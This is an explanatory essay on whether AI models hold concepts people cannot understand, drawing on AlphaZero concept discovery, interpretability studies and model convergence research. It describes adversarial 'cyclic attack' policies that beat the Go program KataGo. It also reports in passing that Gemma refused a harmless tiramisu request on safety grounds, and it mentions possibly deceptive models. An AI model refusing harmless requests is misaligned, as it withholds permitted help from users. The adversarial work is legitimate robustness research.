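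A model may also produce a result that people can verify but do not understand. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which work with a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof's 17 million lines as correct. Anyone who trusts the checking software has good reason to believe the theorem, even without knowing why it is true.

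The strongest claim is that a model uses alien concepts, which people could not grasp however well someone explained them. Nobody has confirmed an example, so people who take the idea seriously usually argue by analogy. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

### Machine-only knowledge and alien concepts

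In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe the difference between people and machines with two sets. *H* contains people's concepts and knowledge and the abilities these make possible, and *M* contains the same for a machine. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, is what both know. *H* − *M* is what only people know, and *M* − *H* is what only the machine knows. *M* − *H* includes new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, but not strength that comes purely from computing power.

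The size of *M* − *H* depends on whose knowledge *H* includes. For any chatbot, *M* − *H* is very large if *H* is one person's knowledge, but it contains only new discoveries if *H* is everything that anyone knows. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because people have studied it for so long that *H* is fairly easy to estimate. *M* − *H* also changes over time, since whatever people learn from a machine becomes part of *H*.

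*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the work, concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but that is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". However, the researchers tested only a small selection of concepts, after discarding any they could not teach to another AI system. The result shows that people can learn part of *M* − *H*, but whether they can learn the rest remains unknown.

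Ayonrinde and Jaburi use similar notation for a narrower question. They write *C*_M for the concepts a machine understands and *C*_H for those a person understands. The machine's extra concepts are *C*_M \ *C*_H, where the backslash means the same as the minus sign above. People could learn some of these with effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest are the alien concepts, *C*_A, on which the model's computation depends but which nobody could translate into human terms:

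*C*_A ⊂ *C*_M \ *C*_H.

It is hard to tell whether an unexplained concept is beyond human understanding or just hasn't been explained yet. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general concept behind the move. If someone later explained that concept, it would show that people could have learned it all along.

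Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, and in its weak form, most of it. Both forms assume that people have as much time as they need, as well as memory aids, good explanations and other tools. The principle applies only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

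They also say that they offer no arguments for the conjecture. They say it must be true if reverse-engineering neural networks is to succeed, which gives researchers a reason to hope it is true but is not evidence for it.

The weak form also depends on how one measures "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention one measure, the share of variation in behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Suppose a chess program plays ordinary moves 95% of the time and wins because of the other 5%. An explanation of the ordinary moves would score highly but miss everything that makes the program better than people.

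### An argument for optimism

The physicist David Deutsch does offer an argument, in a 2011 book called *The Beginning of Infinity*. A forum discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes the main passage, which is a reply to Rees's remark about chimpanzees. Its steps are roughly these:

1. If one mind can understand something that another cannot, the second mind either lacks speed and memory or differs from the first in kind.
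2. People can make up for a lack of speed or memory with tools. Deutsch quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."
3. There is no difference in kind. Brains and computers are already universal, meaning that each can carry out any computation the other can, given enough time and memory. Anyone who thinks something would still be out of reach is really claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.
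4. People can therefore understand anything that can be explained at all.

The step about tools is open to question. In an interview with Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer disputed that people can easily expand the memory and speed of their brains. A language model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a person who did one per second, without sleeping, would need about 440 years to produce a single token. A computer can do the work in a fraction of a second, but then the person sees only the result. One participant in the forum discussion argued that any understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together. Tools seem to help people understand when they return something short enough to think about, such as a graph or a formula.

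The same interviewer asked whether all people can explain what the cleverest people can. In an American literacy survey, 21–24% of adults scored at the lowest level, where people have trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Could they have invented quantum computing? An optimist can reply that the survey result reflects schooling more than capacity. But it is unclear whose understanding the optimist means. An idea that a few specialists grasp after decades of study is in one sense within human understanding, even though it is out of reach for nearly everybody.

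The argument depends mainly on the premise of universality, in the third step. Precise mathematical results about what universal machines can calculate guarantee that a patient enough person could run any neural network by hand. That person would understand the network only if following every step is enough for understanding.

### Following every step

Following every step of a network's computation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 is a good test case because people now understand it. Someone with a calculator could work through all its multiplications and correctly predict its answers without noticing that it places numbers on circles. Nanda and colleagues understood the network by finding a description in terms of angles, which also explained why it would be right about pairs it wasn't trained on. A reader who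 knows the two trigonometric identities can understand the method without working through a single case.

A participant in the forum discussion makes the same point using the example of a young child, who could learn to perform the logical operations that make up any computation but would not know what they were for. If the child forgot an operation, the child could not work it out again.

Another participant replied that Deutsch does not treat computing as the same thing as explaining, because the passage has a separate argument against differences in kind. That reading is fair, but it leaves the conclusion resting on the comparison with the supernatural, which is not a strong argument. A concept that only a larger mind could hold at once would be odd but not supernatural, since the world would still be explicable, though not to us. People also cannot easily check whether they are universal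 explainers by examining their own thinking, because they would not notice the absence of thoughts they cannot have.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys used the term "epistemic opacity" for a related problem. A computation is opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A long climate simulation is opaque even to the scientists who wrote its equations, because no one can survey the billions of operations that produce its forecast.

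Every step of an opaque computation may be simple, so opacity doesn't show that machines have alien concepts, though pessimists sometimes cite it as if it did. An opaque computation is much more like a proof that has been verified but not read, where people rely on the result because they have reason to trust the process that produced it. And since people can understand a method without following its steps, someone may later find a short explanation of a computation that is far too long to read.

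### Minds closed to some ideas

The philosopher Colin McGinn has given the best-known argument that humans can never understand some ideas. On his view, a mind is "cognitively closed" to a theory if it cannot form the concepts the theory needs. More time and paper would not help such a mind, just as they would not help a dog learn calculus. McGinn thinks human minds may be closed to the solutions of several old philosophical problems, including free will and how the brain gives rise to consciousness.

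Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that people do not think with their brains alone. They also use many devices that extend the mind, and can combine them in new ways without limit. The authors argue that anyone who claims a problem is beyond human understanding should therefore have to show that no combination of devices would bring people closer to a solution. This demand is reasonable, and McGinn and his supporters have not met it. But shifting the burden of proof does not show that the optimists are right. An unlimited supply of combinations may still leave some ideas out, just as the infinite set of even numbers leaves out every odd number.

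AI could provide better evidence of knowledge beyond human understanding than philosophical puzzles do. No known mind understands how the brain gives rise to consciousness, so the lack of a solution may mean only that the problem is hard or badly posed. A network that reliably solved problems with a concept nobody could explain would at least show that something can use the concept. Even then, researchers might fail to explain it only because of flaws in their tools, as happened when a sparse autoencoder broke up Goodfire's rhyme curve.

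### Regularities with no short description

Optimists also tend to assume that anything a model knows can be explained at a manageable length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation lets people reproduce or predict many observations from something much shorter. By this standard, nobody can understand a sequence with no regularities.

A counting argument shows that most sequences are like this. There are 2ⁿ sequences of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than *n* − 10 bits. Fewer than one sequence in 1,024 can therefore have a description that saves more than ten bits, however long the sequence is.

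A model that predicts new cases must have found some regularity, so pure randomness is not the main worry. But a real regularity can still take a very long time to state. Suppose the shortest full account of how proteins fold took 10¹⁰ bits. At 2 bits per weight, it would fit into a model with 5 billion weights, but it would be about ten times as much as Landauer thought a person learns in a lifetime. Every idea in it might be easy, but it could have an immense number of exceptions and special cases, like the irregular verbs of a language with millions of verbs. People could understand any part of it, and perhaps a useful approximation, but nobody could take in the whole, so the strong form of optimism could fail even if people could understand every concept involved.

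Other processes follow a short rule, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that the only way to find out what some of them will do is to run them. People can then understand the rule completely and still not foresee the outcome.

It is hard to know when one of these situations applies, because no general method can find the shortest description of a sequence. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with systems of circles for well over a thousand years before Kepler found a shorter account. So teaching a concept to one person refutes the claim that the concept is alien. Failed attempts can't prove the claim, however many there are, but they are some evidence for it, especially if people who are good at finding explanations keep failing as their tools improve.

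### Whether stronger models become stranger

It is hard to establish directly that a concept is strange, but one can ask whether models become easier or harder to understand as they become more capable. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), described a conjecture about this by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI.

In Olah's sketch, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and form confused ones instead. Interpretability then rises again as stronger models form clearer concepts, until they reach about human level. Beyond that point it falls, because the concepts remain clear but become increasingly alien. Olah's evidence for the rise came from image classifiers, where the 2014 network InceptionV1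 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet.

Olah confirmed in the comments that the account was accurate and explained the falling part. He said the strange abstractions would be extremely useful to anyone who internalised them, but would "take more and more effort to understand". On this picture, abstractions become gradually harder to understand, with no sharp boundary between the familiar and the alien. Hubinger suggested that the fall might disappear if AI systems helped people inspect the models.

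Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, found the evidence weak. When researchers searched for the images that most strongly activated a unit in a classifier, they often got bizarre pictures, which suggested that they had not really understood what the unit represented. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find by examining the internals of the system that holds it, just as neuroscientists cannot identify ordinary human concepts from the wiring of a brain.

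Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, have since measured how well people understand the features of six image models. Two were trained on labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which are trained more broadly and used for many tasks. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Each participant saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture, and the researchers scaled their scores so that 50 was chance. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were.

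| Model | Training data | Click score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

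People understood the features of every foundation model less well than those of ViT-B, the traditional model of the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2, although their click scores for it were the lowest. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which work for the task but make little sense to people.

There are more ordinary explanations. ViT-B learned from categories that people had chosen, so it is not surprising that its features suit human categories. The best predictor of a model's score was how concentrated its features were in one part of the picture (a correlation of 0.91 with the click score). DINOv3, whose training encourages concentrated features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2. The whole session took 10–13 minutes, so the study measured what untrained people can see more or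 less at a glance, and a feature that takes an hour to learn would count as obscure.

Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that capability and interpretability are unrelated. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. Interpretability's correlations with accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classifying images and between −0.54 and −0.77 for dividing images into regions. A third benchmark gave values near zero. These results are compatible both with no relationship and with the falling part of Olah's curve.

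### Whether models converge

Other research compares models with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

Researchers can measure how similarly two models represent the same set of items by comparing which items are close together in each model. If three of the ten nearest neighbours of a beagle picture are the same in both models, the overlap is 0.3. Researchers average this over many items. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items. Huh and colleagues found that similarity between models rises with their capability.

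In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked whether larger models only look more similar. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, but two with 24 layers each give 576, so the best score would be higher by chance alone. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one model's beagle might be paired with the other's teapot, and measured the similarity that arose by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that most of the upward trend in the overall measures disappeared after this correction, while the trend in neighbour overlap remained. This means that larger models matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

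Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some kind of convergence overwhelming but finds no agreement on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, suggesting that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. The growing agreement about neighbours is the best-supported finding, but it is modest, because two models can both place beagles next to basset hounds for different reasons.

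Convergence among models would not guarantee that people can understand them. Human minds would also have to be converging on the same representation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses this assumption to predict that larger models should match recordings of brain activity better than smaller ones. But if human minds are only at an early stage of that convergence, stronger models could become more like one another and less like human minds.

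Chess provides some evidence that human and machine concepts overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. The result suggests that some concepts are useful enough for very different learners to find them. We can infer little from it about how many other concepts the network has, because the probes looked only for concepts that people had already named.

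### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim of Google DeepMind expect the gap between models and people to widen. Models seemed to become more like people while they were catching up with human ability, but as they overtake it, more of what they do will depend on things people don't yet know. The researchers therefore propose inventing new words for machine concepts. They expect even apparently shared concepts to differ in detail. A unit labeled "sentiment" probably doesn't match exactly what people mean by sentiment, and a new word would remind researchers of the difference.

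One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can always describe a new concept in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this but say that long phrases make thinking and talking cumbersome. Without the word "house", nobody would have come up with "houseboat". Their reply makes the proposal practical, but it also means that the proposal does not address alien concepts, because a concept that people can describe in existing words is not alien. They also acknowledge that having a name for a concept does not mean understanding it.

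Their method adds one new token to a language model and trains only that token's vector. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for whatever it rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. When they asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Apparently, Gemma rates answers partly on whether they avoid refusing, a criterion people can easily understand.

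In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained such words for seven simple properties of answers, including flattery and brevity, then asked models to explain them. On average, using the new word moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. Replacing the word in the prompt with Gemma's own English description of it moved them 83% of the way, so the descriptions were mostly accurate. The best single-word synonyms averaged only 39%.

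Gemma suggested a surprising synonym, "lack", for a word that meant "in a single sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because people would not take it to mean "brief". But the concept is familiar, and only its connection with the word is strange. Nearly all of these experiments taught a model something that people already understood, so they have not yet shown that new words can convey an unfamiliar concept from a model to people.

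Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model itself teach people its concepts. It would work out what a particular person already knows and introduce concepts just beyond that. If people can reach every machine concept by such small steps, none is beyond human understanding. But if a concept took a specialist five years to learn and models acquired new ones every month, specialists would fall further behind even though each concept was within human reach. Such teaching also depends on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's internal workings instead when it might be deceptive.

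## What chess and Go programs know that experts did not

Chess and Go are good places to look for knowledge that no human has, because programs now easily beat the best human players at both. But the programs may win more through calculation than knowledge, since they examine far more positions than a person can. Researchers therefore have to separate what a program has learned from what it works out during a game.

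### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone, without training on human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move (the policy) and a forecast of the game's result (the value). A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to look ahead.

The search proceeds in small steps called simulations, each of which follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the search adds the forecast to a running average for every move that led there. Later simulations favour moves with good averages and moves the policy recommends, but also try neglected ones. After a few hundred simulations, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

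The weights start at random, so AlphaZero's first games against itself are little better than random play. But searching ahead improves on the network's first guess, and training teaches the network to match the search's result. Suppose the policy gives three moves 50%, 30% and 20%, and a search of 400 simulations tries them 80, 300 and 20 times. Training then shifts the policy toward 20%, 75% and 5%. It also shifts the value toward the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and that search gives the network a better target. Much of what the weights hold is therefore a condensed version of earlier searches. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same training for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

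### How well the networks play without search

A program's weights hold only the strength that remains when its search is turned off. In the Elo system, which chess players use to measure strength, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between programs with and without search.

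| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The value-only players tried each legal move and chose the one that led to the best forecast, without looking further ahead. With 400 simulations, AlphaZero was 693 points stronger than its policy alone, which it would be expected to beat with a score of about 98%. Deeper search adds more strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a recent self-taught program rose from 1,658 points with its policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

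Neural networks can play chess well without search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the judgements of Stockfish, a leading engine that searches deeply, on positions from 10 million human games. The transformer's rating was 2299 in a tournament and 2895 in fast online games against people. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions not in its training data.

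Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested such networks at the slow pace of serious tournaments. Leela's policy played about as well as the transformer in the tournament, and AlphaZero's was about 500 points weaker. So there is little evidence that the weights alone play better than the best people. The clearly superhuman programs combine a network with search. One of them is the version of Leela with a 191-million-weight network, which won several elite computer tournaments that included Stockfish, according to *Chessformer* (2026).

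The weights can still hold knowledge that a search would take very long to replace. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela saved a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated the position as an easy win for itself, and it continued to do so for more than 100 moves. A network of the same type as Leela's, without search, assigned a probability of 76% to a draw and 93% to the only move that saved the game. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to showcase their network, so it can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur.

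A network may also find a good move but not play it. Miłosz and colleagues cite a study of a smaller Leela network in which the winning move in a puzzle often emerged in the middle layers, before the last layers replaced it with a safer one. When their own starting network failed a puzzle, it ranked the right move second 71% of the time. Playing strength without search therefore underestimates what the weights contain.

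### Human concepts in a self-taught network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations for up to 100,000 positions from human games. The probes had to predict concepts such as whether a player still has both bishops, whether a pawn is pinned to the king, and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. Some of the concepts came from the formula that an older version of Stockfish used to judge positions, and the researchers wrote 116 more themselves.

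Probes for many concepts did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, and then improved rapidly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten of its 20 main layers and then levelled off. Probes on the raw board position or on an untrained network often did much worse, so training had made these concepts easier to read.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position using only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. The best-fitting piece values, measured in pawns, settled close to those beginners are taught, so AlphaZero had learned roughly what each piece is worth by playing itself.

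AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves as it acquired this knowledge, while human players widened theirs. At the start of training, AlphaZero considered all 20 possible first moves about equally good, an uncertainty of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. By the end, this had fallen to 2.86 bits. Recorded human games from before 1800 nearly all begin with the same move, an uncertainty of 0.33 bits, but by the end of the 20th century the figure for top players was 1.87 bits.

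The researchers trained AlphaZero four times and found that a strong preference for a move does not always reflect knowledge. In a popular opening, the Ruy Lopez, experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the trained networks gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave most of it to the alternative. Someone who had seen only one of these networks might have concluded that AlphaZero had discovered which reply was better.

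The probes reveal more about the early layers than the late ones. McGrath and colleagues could not interpret most of the patterns they found in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a transformer with 270 million weights. Probes could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift toward alien representations. They may be right, but the drop could also occur because the late layers have to choose a move and no longer keep familiar concepts in a form that a probe can read.

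### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in *M* − *H*, the knowledge that only the machine has, so they needed a method that, unlike a probe, did not start from human labels. They first compared the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In a late layer, the activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. This suggested that the layer might represent things that do not come up when people play.

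The researchers then took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, 75 Elo points apart, and collected positions in which they preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search liked best with an inferior line that it had also considered. If *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the better line and *z*ₜ⁻ for those of the inferior line, the concept is the vector *v* that solves

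minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*.

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping it small makes most of them zero, so *v* picks out a few activations that distinguish the good plan from the bad one throughout. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

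Suppose a layer has only three activations. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the better line's gives (0, 2, −3) after one move and (1, 2, 2) after the next. Only the second activation is higher in the better line both times. If *v* must score the better line at least 1 point higher after each move, the smallest solution is (0, 0.5, 0), which gives the other two activations no weight. Some margin of this kind is necessary because a vector of zeros would otherwise qualify by scoring both lines equally.

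This method produces many vectors, including some for familiar ideas and some that apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected more positions in which the same vector separated the better line from the worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

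The student then trained on some of the positions to match the final network's move probabilities, and was tested on the rest. It improved much more than a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, it did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The test used the policies without search, so whatever the student learned was stored in its weights.

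The last filter was for novelty. The researchers calculated the main directions along which activations varied in human games, *h*₁ to *h*ₖ, and in AlphaZero's games, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ. They then measured how well a mixture of each set could rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢaᵢ*‖².

Each minimum is the error left by the best mixture of directions, where *βᵢ* and *γᵢ* are the amounts of each. If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty score is 0.2. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

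The score measures what is unusual in human games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in them because opponents avoid it. The method also found its vectors in AlphaZero's games, which biases the score in AlphaZero's favor. A better test of novelty is whether the strongest players miss the idea.

### Four world champions

Schut and colleagues worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, but was never told which puzzles shared a concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

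| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages in the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The percentages in the 2023 version imply that the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it, a rise from 25% to 46%. The published version has one puzzle fewer for the fourth grandmaster, which makes the final figure 47%.

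One of the concepts involves improving a piece's position with quiet moves to prepare an unusual sacrifice many moves later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the shelter of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and get a lasting advantage. Such a sacrifice normally loses, and it would lose here if the pawn had not advanced.

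In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero sacrificed a pawn in front of its own king. A grandmaster described the idea as "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues concede that it is hard to say exactly what the examples have in common. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing for long-term gain are old. The new part seems to be AlphaZero's judgement of when these ideas outweigh the usual rules about material and king safety.

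How much the grandmasters learned is less certain. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an average) of 0.12. But it also reports that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Those results require a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain can still pass the usual test of statistical significance, but only by a modest margin.

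The study also had no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have realised after the first round that the answers were strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they doubt that such experienced players would be easy to prime. A control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as one of the student networks did. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned these particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style.

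The grandmasters scored a point only when they chose the same move as AlphaZero. They could therefore score by guessing what AlphaZero would play, and got no credit for a different move that was equally good. No one tested whether they played better afterwards. In networks, at least, getting better at puzzles can leave overall play weaker. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network further on puzzles alone, it became much better at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points.

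The strongest evidence for new knowledge comes from the first round, in which four of the best players in history, with time to think, chose AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the positions. Some of that gap comes from search, since AlphaZero looked ahead before choosing. But the student networks had learned to choose many of these moves without search, which suggests that weights can hold much of the knowledge.

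### Move 37 and the players who came after

The most famous example of a machine's novel idea is still move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and each other's stones. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's, at a stage when experts normally play closer to the edge. AlphaGo won the game.

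Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo first learned from human games, and it estimated that a human player would choose Move 37 about once in 10,000 times. Its search selected the move despite that estimate, so Move 37 is a doubtful example of knowledge held in the weights, at least those of the policy network. But a network also produced the forecasts that guided the search, and we can't tell from the move alone how much the choice depended on those forecasts and how much on the search.

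*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 with the moves a Go program would have made. Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more likely to be good.

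These results come from real games and a much larger sample than four grandmasters. However, the study again uses a program's evaluations to score human play. Professionals now train with such programs, and someone who had memorised the openings a program rates highly would score well without knowing why they work. The study therefore shows that human play moved toward the programs' play, but not that people acquired the programs' concepts.

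### Beating superhuman programs

A program can play Go better than anyone alive and still not know everything that an amateur knows. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed this with an opponent, called an adversary, trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo's network plays at about the level of a weak professional without search and is superhuman with a modest amount of it. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, and could still win when KataGo used 10 million.

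The winning trick, called the cyclic attack, relies on the rule that a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Novices can easily learn to defend against it.

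KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. In one, a defender and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a very different design, in case the old design caused the weakness. The defended programs usually beat the adversaries they had trained against, and Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries.

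| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

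The last of these attacks took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the weakness is not limited to one type of network. More search helped the defenders but did not solve the problem.

To a person, the rings look much alike, and the defence is always to count the empty points next to the ring and act before they run out. The programs had evidently not learned this rule, only how to handle the particular kinds of ring in their training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side exploits it or learns to correct it.

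These defeats happen when an opponent steers KataGo into positions that ordinary play almost never produces. Elsewhere, it is still far better than any person, but its knowledge is missing at least one thing that most club players understand. This matters for anyone who learns from such a program, because its evaluations are often the only answers available. For example, a student who trusted KataGo's evaluation of a surrounded ring of stones would wrongly learn that the ring was safe.

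## What models trained on scientific and medical data know

In medicine, unlike in Go, researchers can often check a model's answers against independent evidence, such as patients' records, even when no specialist can tell how the model reached them. Researchers have used these records to show that networks can detect information in medical images that doctors did not know was there.

### Sex in a photograph of the eye

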